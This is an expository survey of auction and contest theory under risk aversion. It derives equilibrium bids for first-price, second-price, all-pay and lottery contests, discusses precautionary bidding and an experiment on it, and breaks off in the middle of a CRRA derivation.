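# Risk-averse bidders in auctions and contests: how concave utility changes equilibrium and why formulas are often lost

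## Auctions, contests and what quasilinear utility assumes

An auction is a rule that turns bids into a winner and a set of payments. Economists study auctions as games because each bidder's best bid depends on the others' bids, which nobody knows in advance. Contests are similar. Firms that lobby for a licence, for example, spend money to improve their chances of winning it, and the losers do not get their money back. In textbook models of both, participants care only about their average profit, so they are indifferent to risk.

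Four games recur in this literature:

- In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays that bid.
- In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid also wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid.
- In an all-pay auction, the highest bid wins and every bidder pays their own bid, losers included.
- In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, more effort raises the chance of winning without ensuring it, and everyone bears the cost of their own effort.

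Sealed tenders for public contracts are usually first-price auctions. The open ascending auction used in art sales is close to a second-price auction, because the winner pays roughly what the runner-up was willing to pay (Riley and Samuelson, 1981, *Optimal Auctions*).

Suppose n bidders compete for an item, and a bidder's value v is the most they would pay for it. Under independent private values, each bidder knows their own v and treats the rivals' values as independent draws from a distribution F. Since F(v) is the chance that one draw falls below v, the chance that all n−1 rivals have lower values is G(v) = F(v)^(n−1).

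"Private" means that learning a rival's value would not change one's own. In real sales, values are often only partly private. Riley and Samuelson cite Shell's purchase of Belridge Oil for $3.6 billion in a sealed-bid auction with some twenty prospective buyers. Bids presumably differed partly because Belridge was a better fit with some buyers' other operations, which is a private difference in value. They also differed because buyers held different beliefs about how much the oil was worth, and a rival's bid is evidence about that.

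The usual prediction for such a game is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder follows a bidding rule and none gains by departing from it, given their beliefs about rivals' values. When the bidders are alike, the natural candidate is an equilibrium in which they all follow the same increasing rule b(v). The bidder with the highest value then wins, and a bidder with value v wins with probability G(v).

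### Two numbers for every bid

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, assumes that buyers and seller are risk neutral, with utility that is additively separable in money and the item. The common name for this is quasilinear utility. A winner's payoff is v minus what they pay, a loser's payoff is minus whatever they pay, and only the average counts. If a bid wins with chance q and costs m on average, its expected payoff is

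qv − m.

Under quasilinear utility, two bids with the same probability of winning, q, and the same expected payment, m, are equally good, whether the payment is certain or variable and whether the bidder pays only after winning or regardless of the outcome.

The simplest worked case has two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], so that F(v) = G(v) = v.

In the first-price auction, if the rival bids half their value, a bid of b ≤ 1/2 wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. The expected payoff, 2b(v − b), is greatest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so b(v) = v/2 is an equilibrium.

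In the second-price auction, bidding v is optimal whatever the bidder believes about the rival, because her own bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. As Riley and Samuelson point out, bidding below v changes the outcome only when the rival's bid lies between her bid and v, and she then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding above v changes the outcome only by adding purchases at a price above v.

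In the all-pay auction, the equilibrium bid is b(v) = v²/2. A bidder with value v who bids as if their value were x pays x²/2 for certain and wins with probability x. The expected payoff xv − x²/2 is greatest at x = v, so nobody gains by bidding as if they had a different value.

The bids differ across the three formats, but a bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average in each. In the first-price auction, they win with probability v and pay v/2 when they do. In the second-price auction, they also win with probability v, and then pay the rival's value, which averages v/2 when it is below v. In the all-pay auction, they pay v²/2 whether they win or lose. The average of v²/2 over all values of v is 1/6, so the seller expects 1/3 from the two bidders.

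For other distributions and more bidders, Riley and Samuelson derive the first-price bid as

b(v) = v − [∫₀ᵛ G(s) ds] / G(v),

taking the lowest value to be zero and the seller to accept any bid. With n uniform bidders this comes to (n−1)v/n. The all-pay bid is vG(v) − ∫₀ᵛ G(s) ds. Both are closed forms, meaning explicit expressions that involve at most an integral of known functions.

The shared revenue of 1/3 follows from the revenue equivalence theorem, which Myerson proved independently of Riley and Samuelson. With risk-neutral bidders and independent private values, auctions raise the same expected revenue if they allocate the item the same way for each set of values and give a bidder with the lowest possible value the same payoff. The proof uses only q and m, not the bidding rule.

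This makes it possible to calculate the seller's expected revenue even in unusual auctions. Riley and Samuelson describe a "sad loser" auction for the two uniform bidders. Each pays an entry fee of 1/4, the high bidder wins the item and gets their bid back, and the low bidder forfeits theirs. An equilibrium exists even though bids grow without limit as v approaches 1. The seller's expected revenue is 5/12, the same as in a first-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, because in both formats bidders with values below 1/2 stay out and otherwise the bidder with the higher value wins.

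### Effort in a lottery contest

The basic lottery contest has no private information. All n contestants compete for the same prize R, everyone knows its worth, and the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in effort levels. A contestant who exerts effort x when total effort is X wins with chance x/X, so the risk-neutral payoff is

R·x/X − x.

If everyone exerts the same effort x, one more unit from a single contestant raises that contestant's chance of winning at the rate (n−1)/(n²x). In equilibrium this gain, multiplied by R, must equal the unit cost of effort, which gives

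x = (n−1)R/n².

Two contestants spend R/4 each, and ten spend 9R/100 each. Total effort is (n−1)R/n, so rent dissipation (total effort as a share of the prize) is (n−1)/n. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, note that Tullock introduced the model partly in response to an older view that competition would consume the whole prize. In his model, total effort approaches the value of the prize only as the number of contestants grows without limit.

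### Measuring dislike of risk

Suppose a fair coin pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of 50. A risk-averse person would rather have 50 for sure than take this gamble. Economists represent this preference with a concave utility function u, which means each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. With u(y) = √y, the gamble has expected utility (10 + 0)/2 = 5. A sure 25 gives the same utility, so 25 is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount this person values as highly as the gamble. The risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, here 50 − 25 = 25.

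The standard local measure of curvature is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, −u''(y)/u'(y). Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, credit its interpretation to John Pratt. The measure has an especially simple form for two families of utility function.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) means exponential utility, u(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α, for which absolute risk aversion equals α at every y. At α = 0.02 the coin's certainty equivalent is about 28.3, however rich the person is.

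Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) means power utility, u(y) = y^(1−r) with r between 0 and 1. Absolute risk aversion is then r/y, which falls as y grows. The square root is the case r = 1/2. The size of the risk premium depends heavily on what y includes. If a person with 1,000 in the bank applies the square root to total wealth, the coin is worth about 49.4 to them and they are nearly risk neutral. In the auction formulas, y is the gain from the auction alone, so outside wealth has no effect and even small stakes can produce a large risk premium. This convention works when the worst outcome is zero. It fails in all-pay auctions and contests, where a loser's gain is negative and the power function is undefined, so a modeller has to include some starting wealth in y.

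*On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) defines one bidder as more risk averse than another if the first bidder's utility function is an increasing, concave transformation of the second's. Such a transformation exists if the first bidder has a higher Arrow-Pratt measure at every level of wealth.

The analysis of contests also involves prudence, which means that utility has a positive third derivative and marginal utility is therefore convex. A prudent person who must take a gamble would rather take it when rich than when poor. Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, points out that CARA and CRRA utility both imply prudence, so it is easy to mistake an effect of prudence for an effect of risk aversion. Quadratic utility has a third derivative of zero, so it allows risk aversion without prudence. In Sahm's example, a risk-averse contestant with quadratic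 utility competes against a risk-neutral one, and both exert effort R/4, the same as if both were risk-neutral.

### What concave utility leaves unchanged

Risk aversion changes how a bidder ranks gambles, but leaves their preferences over sure outcomes quasilinear. Suppose winning at price b gives utility u(v − b), with u increasing and concave. Because u is increasing, v − b still ranks every sure outcome, whatever the curvature of u. For example, a bidder with value 0.8 who wins at 0.5 is exactly as well off as if they had received 0.3 in cash.

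But a bid is nearly always a gamble. In the example with two uniform bidders, if everyone bids by the risk-neutral formulas, a bidder with value 0.8 wins with probability 0.8 and pays 0.32 on average in all three auctions. A risk-neutral bidder is therefore indifferent between the formats. The last column of the table gives the certainty equivalents under CARA utility with α = 2.

| Format | Bid | Gain on winning (chance 0.8) | Gain on losing (chance 0.2) | Average gain | Certainty equivalent |
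|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Second-price | 0.80 | uniform between 0 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| All-pay | 0.32 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

So q and m are no longer enough, because the bidder also cares how the payment varies and whether it is due after a loss. These figures hold bids fixed at the risk-neutral formulas, but risk-averse bidders would bid differently in the first-price and all-pay auctions. They would still bid v in the second-price auction, because whatever their rivals bid, bidding v gives them an outcome at least as good as any other bid would, regardless of their attitude to risk.

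In a more radical departure, wealth alters the value of the item itself. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, allow for this by giving a buyer one utility function for winning and another for losing. They distinguish four cases, where t is the payment and θ is the buyer's private eagerness to have the item.

In their Case 1, the most studied, a winner's utility is U(θ − t) and a loser's is U(−t). This bidder is the concave-but-quasilinear one just described, with θ in place of v.

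Their Case 2 is an item with no fixed money equivalent. The winner gets U(θ + Ψ(−t)), where Ψ is a concave function of money, so θ adds to the utility of money and not to money itself. Suppose the utility of money is the square root of wealth and the item adds 1 to that utility. A buyer with wealth 100 will pay up to 19, since √81 + 1 = √100. A buyer with wealth 400 will pay up to 39 for the same item. Even the ranking of sure outcomes therefore depends on wealth, and "value minus payment" no longer describes it.

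Case 3 covers uncertain quality. The buyer knows only a distribution for the item's value, so winning is itself risky. In Case 4, called intensification, having the item also increases the buyer's enjoyment of the remaining money, so a winner who pays t gets utility (θ + 1)U(θ − t). The buyer would still pay at most θ, but now prefers a win that leaves a surplus of 10 to 10 in cash.

The distinction matters for claims about "non-quasilinear" bidders, because a result for Case 1 need not hold for a buyer whose willingness to pay rises with wealth. Some results carry over. Maskin and Riley prove for quite general preferences that the first-price auction has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and that in the second-price auction each buyer bids the most they would be willing to pay.

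### Four meanings of "intractable"

An economist who calls a model of risk-averse bidding intractable may be making any of four complaints, and some can be valid when others are not.

The condition for an optimal first-price bid is a differential equation, which has an explicit solution under quasilinear utility but usually not under a general concave u. How much this matters depends on the question. Maskin and Riley's existence and uniqueness result needs no formula. Pease and Whitmeyer establish the direction in which equilibrium bids move without solving the equation, by working out which bids become more attractive as risk aversion rises.

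Another complaint is that revenue equivalence no longer offers a shortcut for comparing formats. It requires q and m to describe a bid completely, which they do not under risk aversion, so ranking two auctions means studying the bids themselves. This can still produce a ranking. Riley and Samuelson show that a seller facing risk-averse bidders expects more revenue from a first-price than from a second-price auction, and Maskin and Riley extend the ranking beyond Case 1.

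A contest with risk-averse players may also have several equilibria, whereas the risk-neutral lottery contest has exactly one. Cornes and Hartley construct a contest among ten identical risk-averse players that has a symmetric equilibrium and others in which only three players exert effort. Even with an explicit formula for each equilibrium, we would not know which one to expect.

Finally, finding an equilibrium may take too much computation. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) cites a proof that finding an exact equilibrium is PP-hard for certain simultaneous auctions of several items, which makes the worst cases infeasible in practice. The paper's own method replaces continuous values and bids with a grid and uses a learning algorithm to adjust the bidding strategies until they settle. In standard models with symmetric bidders,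 it finds a close approximation in seconds, and a risk-averse utility function is straightforward to add. Because the hardness proof concerns multi-item auctions, it is not evidence that risk aversion makes a single-item auction hard to solve.

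## Why risk-averse bidders bid more in first-price auctions, and when they bid less

### The condition for an equilibrium bid

The differential equation for the first-price auction expresses a simple trade-off: a higher bid wins more often but leaves a smaller gain. Suppose all of a bidder's rivals follow the same increasing, differentiable rule b. A bidder with value v can then choose any bid b(t) by acting as if their value were t. That bid wins when every rival's value is below t, which has probability G(t), and a loser gets u(0) = 0. Expected utility is therefore

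G(t)·u(v − b(t)).

Its slope in t is

G'(t)·u(v − b(t)) − G(t)·u'(v − b(t))·b'(t).

The first term is the benefit of winning more often. The second is the cost of paying more in all the cases where the bidder would have won anyway. In equilibrium the bidder must do best at t = v, so the two terms must balance there. Setting the slope to zero and solving for b' gives

b'(v) = [G'(v)/G(v)] · [u(v − b(v)) / u'(v − b(v))].

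The factor G'/G is the proportional rate at which the chance of winning rises with v. It equals (n−1)F'(v)/F(v), so it depends on the number of rivals and the distribution of values but not on bidders' utility functions. For n bidders with values uniform on [0,1], it is (n−1)/v.

A bidder's attitude to risk affects the bid only through u/u', the utility of winning divided by the winner's marginal utility of money. This ratio measures in money what the bidder has at stake. To raise the chance of winning by a small proportion ε, a bidder would give up about ε·u/u' of the gain. Suppose the gain is 0.40 and the chance of winning is 80%. For a risk-neutral bidder, u/u' equals the gain, so they would pay up to 0.004 more to raise that chance by 1%, from 80% to 80.8%. With u(y) = √y, u/u' is twice the gain, so the bidder would pay up to 0.008 more.

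The equation also needs a starting point. A bidder with the lowest possible value almost never wins, and competition leaves them no profit, so they bid their value. If the seller sets a minimum price, the starting point is instead the bidder whose value equals that price.

For two bidders with uniformly distributed values, linear utility gives b' = (v − b)/v, whose solution is b = v/2. Square-root utility doubles the right-hand side, and the solution becomes b = 2v/3.

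### Existence and uniqueness without a formula

A zero slope at t = v could mark a minimum or only a local peak rather than the best choice. Maskin and Riley rule this out by requiring that the marginal utility of money fall relative to the utility of winning as a buyer's eagerness for the item rises. When the item has a known money value, this ratio is u'(v − b)/u(v − b). It falls as v rises for every increasing, concave u with u(0) = 0, because the denominator grows and the numerator does not.

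To see why this is enough, take a bidder with value v who considers the bid b(t) for some t below v. A bidder with value t would be indifferent to a small increase from b(t). The bidder with value v gains more from winning, so they strictly prefer to bid higher. If t is above v, they gain less from winning than a bidder with value t would, so they strictly prefer to bid lower. Expected utility therefore rises with t up to t = v and falls afterwards, so b(v) is the best bid on the curve.

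Maskin and Riley also explain the condition in everyday terms. It holds if buyers who value the item more demand a larger price cut to accept a small risk of not getting it.

Their theorem covers two or more buyers whose eagerness levels are drawn independently from one distribution, with positive density on a bounded interval. Utility must be smooth, increasing in money and in eagerness, and concave in money. The seller's minimum price must also leave some type of buyer indifferent between buying and not buying. Buyers less eager than this type stay out. The rest have exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which the bid is an increasing, differentiable function of eagerness.

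The uniqueness proof works by eliminating every other shape the rule could have:

- A more eager buyer cannot bid less than a less eager one, because at least one of the two would then gain by switching to the other's bid.
- The rule cannot have a flat stretch. Buyers on it would tie with positive probability, and any of them could win all those ties by bidding slightly more.
- The rule cannot jump. A buyer just above the jump could bid just below it, pay much less and win almost as often.

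This leaves only continuous, increasing bidding rules. Maskin and Riley show that such a rule must be differentiable and satisfy the differential equation with the correct initial condition. They add that the auction has no asymmetric equilibria under the same assumptions, although a continuum of them can exist if values have no upper bound.

### Why more concave utility raises every bid

Suppose two populations of bidders have the same distribution of values, but the first has utility u and the second has utility û = φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave. The second population is therefore more risk averse. Setting φ(0) = 0 keeps the utility of losing at zero. The equilibrium bidding rules, b for the first population and b̂ for the second, start from the same point, and the claim is that b̂(v) ≥ b(v) for every v.

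The first step is to show that what a bidder has at stake, measured in money, is larger under û. By the chain rule,

û/û' = φ(u) / [φ'(u)·u'].

A concave curve that starts at the origin has an average slope φ(z)/z at least as large as its slope φ'(z) at z. So φ(u)/φ'(u) ≥ u, which gives û/û' ≥ u/u' at every gain from winning. The ratio û/û' also increases with the gain, because û rises and û' does not.

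For the second step, suppose b̂(v) < b(v) at some v. The more risk-averse bidder then gains more from winning, because v − b̂(v) > v − b(v). By the two facts from the first step, û/û' is larger at v − b̂(v) than at v − b(v), and at v − b(v) it is at least u/u'. Since G'/G is the same in both populations, b̂'(v) > b'(v).

So b̂ rises faster than b wherever it lies below b. The two rules start at the same point, so to get below b, b̂ would have to rise more slowly than b somewhere below it, which is impossible. Hence b̂ is never below b. If φ is strictly concave, b̂ is strictly higher at every value above the starting point. If the two rules met at such a value, b̂ would be steeper there, so it would have been below b at slightly lower values, which we have ruled out.

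This is a simplified version of the proof by Pease and Whitmeyer. It works for any smooth concave u, including those for which b has no known formula. Setting φ(z) = z also shows that each utility function has only one solution from a given starting point, since neither of two solutions can fall below the other.

### A higher bid as insurance

The usual explanation for the higher bids is that they insure against losing. In the earlier example of two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], suppose a bidder with value 0.8 faces a risk-neutral rival who bids half their own value. The rival's bid is then uniform between 0 and 0.5. A bid of 0.40 wins with probability 0.8 and gains 0.40 if it wins, so its average gain is 0.32. A bid of 0.50 wins for certain and gains 0.30. A risk-neutral bidder therefore prefers to bid 0.40. A bidder with square-root utility prefers to bid 0.50, because its expected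 utility is √0.30 ≈ 0.55, compared with 0.8 × √0.40 ≈ 0.51 for the lower bid. This bidder gives up 0.02 on average to remove the risk of losing.

The rival is also risk averse, so in equilibrium both bid more. When both have square-root utility, the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.53 and still wins 80% of the time. Each bids more to insure against losing, but their chance of winning remains G(v), and the extra money goes to the seller.

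Pease and Whitmeyer turn the insurance story into a test that applies outside this model. They call one bid safer than another if greater risk aversion can never reverse a preference for it, whatever the bidder believes about rivals and other unknowns. To check whether a bid is safer, one compares what the two bids would earn in each possible situation. Here are the gains for the bidder with value 0.8:

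| Rival's bid | Gain from bidding 0.40 | Gain from bidding 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Between 0.40 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Above 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the two rows where the bids earn different amounts, the higher bid earns 0.30, while the lower bid earns more than that in one row and nothing in the other. The higher bid is therefore safer, because a bidder who chooses it gives up some profit in one case but never ends up with nothing in the other.

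The higher of two first-price bids is safer if two conditions both hold. The first, which Pease and Whitmeyer call "winning cannot hurt", is that the worst outcome of winning with the higher bid is at least as good as the best outcome of losing. The second, which they call "low bids are better winners", is that whenever the lower bid wins, it earns at least as much as the higher bid ever earns when only the higher bid wins.

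A bidder who knows both the item's value and what they get after losing automatically meets both conditions, at least for any bid worth considering. Either condition can fail when the value is uncertain. An oil tract may turn out to be dry, which leaves the winner worse off than if they had lost. Rivals may also bid high because their own surveys found plenty of oil. The tracts that take a high bid to win are then the most valuable, so winning with a low bid is not better than winning with a high one.

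For equilibrium, Pease and Whitmeyer return to bidders who know their own values. These values may be correlated, provided their joint distribution treats all bidders alike, and each bidder's payoff from losing may also depend on their value. When two populations' equilibria are smooth, increasing and symmetric and share the same lowest bid, the more risk-averse population bids at least as much at every value. They do not prove that such equilibria exist. They also list settings in which earlier work found that the classic result need not hold, such as auctions with an uncertain number of bidders, selective entry or a hidden minimum price.

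### Second-price auctions with a known and an unknown value

In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows their value v bids v whatever their attitude to risk. This is because a small change in the bid matters only when it switches the bidder between two sure payoffs, zero from losing and v − p from winning, where p is the highest rival bid.

Maskin and Riley prove that this is the only symmetric equilibrium. With two buyers, there are also many asymmetric equilibria. For example, one buyer bids the highest possible value when their own value exceeds some threshold and bids their own value otherwise, while the other buyer never bids above the threshold. These equilibria also exist under risk neutrality, so risk aversion does not cause them.

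Suppose now that the winner learns the item's worth W only after the sale. A bidder with private information v, often called a signal, can again choose among the bids β(t). They win when the highest rival signal T is below t, and they pay β(T). Raising t slightly changes the outcome only when T is almost exactly t, in which case the bidder swaps the sure payoff from losing for the gamble W − β(t). At the equilibrium choice t = v, the bidder must be indifferent to this swap:

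E[u(W − β(v)) | T = v] = u(0) = 0.

The bidder conditions on T = v because a tie with the strongest rival may itself be informative about W.

Now replace u by the more concave φ(u). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

E[φ(u(W − β(v))) | T = v] ≤ φ(E[u(W − β(v)) | T = v]) = φ(0) = 0.

At the old price, the more risk-averse bidder would rather lose. The price must fall to restore indifference, so the bid β(v) must fall too. Pease and Whitmeyer prove this for all smooth, increasing symmetric equilibria in which the payoff from losing is known. The same argument applies to auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one unit and every winner pays the highest losing bid.

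When a bid is pivotal, the bidder is therefore choosing between losing, which gives a certain payoff, and winning, which is a gamble. In a first-price auction with a known value, losing is the bad outcome of a gamble, and a higher bid makes it less likely.

### First-price auctions for risky objects

When the object is risky and the auction is first-price, a higher bid insures against losing but also makes the bidder more likely to end up holding the risk. Suppose the item is worth v + z to the winner, where z averages zero, is independent of all values, and becomes known only after the sale. Averaging over z inside the earlier derivation gives

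b'(v) = [G'(v)/G(v)] · E[u(v − b + z)] / E[u'(v − b + z)].

Risk lowers the numerator because it makes winning worth less to a risk-averse bidder. If the bidder is prudent, risk also raises the denominator, because an extra unit of money is worth more on average to someone who carries a risk. Both changes make the bid rise more slowly.

Esö and White (2004), in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions*, study bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion, whose aversion to a given gamble falls as they get richer. They prove that when the object becomes riskier, such bidders cut their bids by more than the extra risk premium. These bidders are therefore better off competing for a risky object than for a safe one with the same average value. The theorem covers first-price, second-price and open ascending auctions, and it allows a bidder's value to depend on what rivals know.

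CARA utility is the boundary case. Since u'(y) = 1 − α·u(y) for CARA, two prospects with the same expected utility also have the same expected marginal utility. A risky gain therefore has the same effect in the equation as its certainty equivalent. Esö and White (2001), in the working paper of the same title, note that CARA bidders therefore reduce their bids by exactly the risk premium, and that the added risk leaves them neither better nor worse off.

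An example shows how the two motives combine. Two bidders have average values uniform between 1 and 2, and one of them has an average value of 1.8. The risk-averse bids below assume both bidders have CARA utility with α = 2.

| Object | First-price, risk neutral | First-price, risk averse | Second-price, risk neutral | Second-price, risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure value | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
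| Plus or minus 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| Plus or minus 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.71 |

With a small risk in the object's value, the insurance motive still dominates in the first-price auction, and risk-averse bidders bid more than risk-neutral ones, but they bid less when the risk is larger. The claim that risk aversion raises first-price bids therefore applies when bidders know, or nearly know, what the object is worth to them.

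With decreasing absolute risk aversion, bids fall further. Suppose a bidder with square-root utility stands to gain either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. This gamble has a certainty equivalent of 0.4, and for a sure gain of 0.4, u/u' is 0.8. For the gamble, expected utility divided by expected marginal utility is only 0.6, because extra money would raise utility a lot if the gain turned out to be 0.1. The bidder will therefore pay less for a better chance of winning the gamble than for a better chance of winning its cash equivalent. Esö and White compare this to precautionary saving, in which people save more when their future income becomes uncertain.

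Risk in the object's value could also push bids up, because under some conditions carrying one risk makes people more averse to others, including the risk of losing the auction. Esö and White show that this effect never outweighs the precautionary effect when absolute risk aversion is decreasing. With independent values, their proof resembles the no-crossing argument. In a first-price equilibrium, a bidder's expected utility rises with v at a rate equal to G(v) times the expected marginal utility of money after winning. If bidders with value v were equally well off with the safe object and the risky one, their expected marginal utility would be higher with the risky one, so their expected utility would rise faster with v when the object is risky. The lowest type gets the same utility in both auctions, so every higher type does better with the risky object.

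In second-price auctions, a bidder lowers their bid by the risk premium they would need if they won and made no profit on average. The winner usually pays less than they bid, which leaves them richer and less averse to the risk. If rivals have cut their bids in the same way, the discount the winner receives is therefore larger than the compensation they need.

In their numerical calculations for first-price auctions with CRRA bidders, Esö and White found that the precautionary effect reached 10 to 15% of the bid. They conclude that sellers who remove uncertainty about an object raise their revenue by more than the risk premium, at least with a fixed number of bidders. If bidders can choose which auctions to enter, however, risky objects should attract more of them. They suggest this could help explain why online auctions of unseen goods from strangers are so popular, but they do not test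 the idea.

### Risk that comes from rivals' information

The uncertainty can also come from information that only rivals have. Esö and White work out a first-price auction in which two bidders receive independent signals, uniform on [0,1], and have CRRA utility with parameter r. If each bidder's signal is simply their own value, a bidder with signal s bids s/(2 − r), which rises with risk aversion. If the object is worth the average of the two signals to both, each bids s/2, whatever r is.

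Risk aversion does not change bids in this common-value case, because a bidder's desire to win more often exactly offsets the reluctance to pay more for a risky gain. The winner gains half the rival's signal, so the narrowest wins are the most profitable, which is how the condition that low bids are better winners can fail.

A common value also makes the object worth less on average to the winner, because the rival's signal is lower than the winner's, so risk-neutral bidders are worse off. But Esö and White find that bidders do better in the common-value auction when r exceeds about 0.745, because they do not compete their profits away through higher bids.

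Hu and Zou (2008), in *Auctions under Payoff Uncertainty*, reach the opposite of the classic conclusion. In their model, all bidders face the same distribution of future payoffs from a licence or contract but differ in how much they dislike losses. A bidder who pays c gets the expected profit minus h times a measure of the expected shortfall below c, where h is private information. Bidders with a higher h bid less in both first-price and second-price auctions. In an example with payoffs uniform on [0,1], second-price bids fall from 0.50 for a bidder with h = 0 to about 0.41 for one with h = 1. First-price bids in this example have to be computed numerically, but Hu and Zou prove that they also fall as h rises.

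They point out that the classic result depends on a sure private value, but their own result depends just as much on its assumptions. They assume that bidders dislike only losses. Such bidders would act as if risk neutral when bidding for a sure object, so the assumption rules out the motive to insure against missing a profit. Their result also ranks bidders within a single auction, whereas the classic theorem covers what happens when all bidders become more risk averse at once.

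### An experiment on precautionary bidding

Precautionary bidding is hard to test with field data because an observer rarely knows how risky an object seems to bidders or how averse they are to that risk. In *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2010) avoided this problem by first measuring each person's certainty equivalents for gambles, then auctioning both the gambles and the equivalent sure amounts.

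Seventy-five students at the University of Munich took part, in five sessions of fifteen. They first stated the lowest price at which they would sell each of eleven gambles, all with two equally likely payoffs. A computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was at least the stated price, the student would sell at the offered price, and otherwise would play the gamble. Because the stated price affects whether the student sells but not the amount received, an expected-utility maximiser should state their true certainty equivalent.

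After twelve practice auctions at a tenth of the stakes, the students bid in twelve first-price auctions in groups of three, with €10 each to bid from. The experimenters tended to group students with similar attitudes to risk, to approximate the theory's identical bidders. They paid out one auction, chosen at random.

Two of the gambles each student had valued earlier reappeared in the auctions, though the students did not know this. For instance, a student who had valued an even chance of €6.36 or €2.36 at €4.21 would bid in one auction for an object worth exactly €4.21 and in another for an object worth €4.36 plus or minus €2, which is the same gamble. If risk affected bids only through the risk premium, the two bids should be about equal.

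In 109 of the 150 matched pairs, the student bid less for the gamble than for the safe object, and in 35 they bid more. In a regression, students shaded their bids by about 15 cents per euro of value when the object was safe. When it was risky, they shaded by another 18 cents per euro of certainty equivalent, so the total discount roughly doubled.

Kocher and colleagues considered several ways the measurement could have produced this gap. People might overstate their selling prices, which would make the sure amounts too generous. Describing a gamble as "plus or minus €2" might make it feel like a possible loss, which the original description did not. And a student who stated too high a price by mistake would later seem to underbid for the gamble. When they dropped either the least risk-averse valuations or the least risk-averse students, the extra shading remained between 13 and 23 cents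 per euro.

To check the other two explanations, they ran the experiment again with 75 new students and inferred certainty equivalents from choices between each gamble and a series of sure amounts. The new method did not produce lower certainty equivalents, and the extra shading grew to 28 cents per euro. The students also accepted or rejected six bets that offered an even chance of winning €6 or losing between €2 and €7, a common measure of loss aversion. Those who rejected four or more bets reduced their bids for risky objects more than the others did. Loss aversion therefore explains some of the gap, but more than 20 cents per euro remained after allowing for it.

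The published version, *An experimental study of precautionary bidding* (2015), presents the experiment as the first empirical demonstration of precautionary motives in a strategic setting. The evidence that risk lowers bids is stronger than the evidence on how much it lowers them. Kocher and colleagues estimated a CRRA utility function for each student and used it to predict equilibrium bids. In the main experiment, the predictions closely matched bids for safe objects but were too high for risky ones. The formula used for these predictions has no term for the added risk, so it cannot show whether bids fell by as much as Esö and White's theory would predict. In the second experiment, the students also bid more for safe objects than their estimated risk aversion implied.

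## Which utility functions still give an explicit bidding formula

More risk-averse bidders bid more for an object of known value, and the proof needs no formula. Predicting how much more they bid, or what the seller will earn, means solving the first-price equation

b'(v) = [G'(v)/G(v)] · [u(v − b(v)) / u'(v − b(v))].

The difficulty is that the unknown b sits inside both u and u'. A change of variable isolates it. Let z(v) = u(v − b(v)) be the utility that a bidder with value v gets from winning. By the chain rule, z' = u'(v − b)·(1 − b'), and substituting for b' gives

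z' = h(z) − (G'/G)·z.

Here h(z) is the marginal utility of money to a winner whose utility is z. It equals u' evaluated at the gain that gives utility z. Once z is known, the bid is v minus that gain.

The second term is linear in z and the same for every utility function, so only h changes with the utility function. For a risk-neutral bidder, h(z) = 1. Multiplying the equation by G then gives (Gz)' = G, and integrating gives the familiar risk-neutral bid. For a risk-averse bidder, h falls as z rises. Maskin and Riley show that a unique symmetric solution exists under their conditions, but whether it has an explicit formula depends on the shape of h.

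### Constant absolute risk aversion

Under CARA utility, u' = e^(−αy) = 1 − αu, so h(z) = 1 − αz. CARA, with risk neutrality as its limit, is the only concave utility for which h is a straight line. The equation becomes

z' = 1 − (α + G'/G)·z,

which is linear. Multiplying by e^(αv)G(v) and integrating gives

z(v) = [∫₀ᵛ e^(αs)G(s) ds] / [e^(αv)G(v)].

To recover the bid, use 1 − αz = e^(−α(v − b)) and integrate by parts. With Y as the highest rival value, whose distribution is G, the result is

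b(v) = (1/α) ln E[e^(αY) | Y ≤ v].

A risk-neutral bidder bids the average of Y, given that Y is below v. A CARA bidder bids more, because the exponential gives extra weight to high values of Y.

The formula can be rearranged as u(v − b(v)) = E[u(v − Y) | Y ≤ v]. The winner of a second-price auction pays Y, so a CARA bidder's first-price bid is the certain payment they find as good as that uncertain one. The chance of winning is G(v) in both auctions, so CARA bidders are indifferent between the two formats. *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* (Matthews, 1987) established this result for independent private values.

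For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the formula becomes

b(v) = (1/α) ln[(e^(αv) − 1)/(αv)].

A bidder with value 1 bids 0.5 under risk neutrality, about 0.541 at α = 1 and about 0.677 at α = 5. As α grows without limit, the bid approaches v. The fraction of value that a bidder offers depends only on αv, so a bidder with value 0.2 at α = 5 offers the same 54.1% as a bidder with value 1 at α = 1. CARA bidders with low values behave almost as if they were risk neutral, because they have little to lose.

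### Constant relative risk aversion

Power utility makes h a power of z:

h(z) = (1 − r)·z^(−r/(1−r)).

The equation is now nonlinear, but it belongs to a type that mathematicians have long known how to solve, the Bernoulli equation, which becomes linear when some power of the unknown replaces the unknown itself. Here the right power is 1/(1−r), and z^(1/(1−r)) is simply the gain y = v − b. The gain satisfies

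y' = 1 − [1/(1−r)]·(G'/G)·y.

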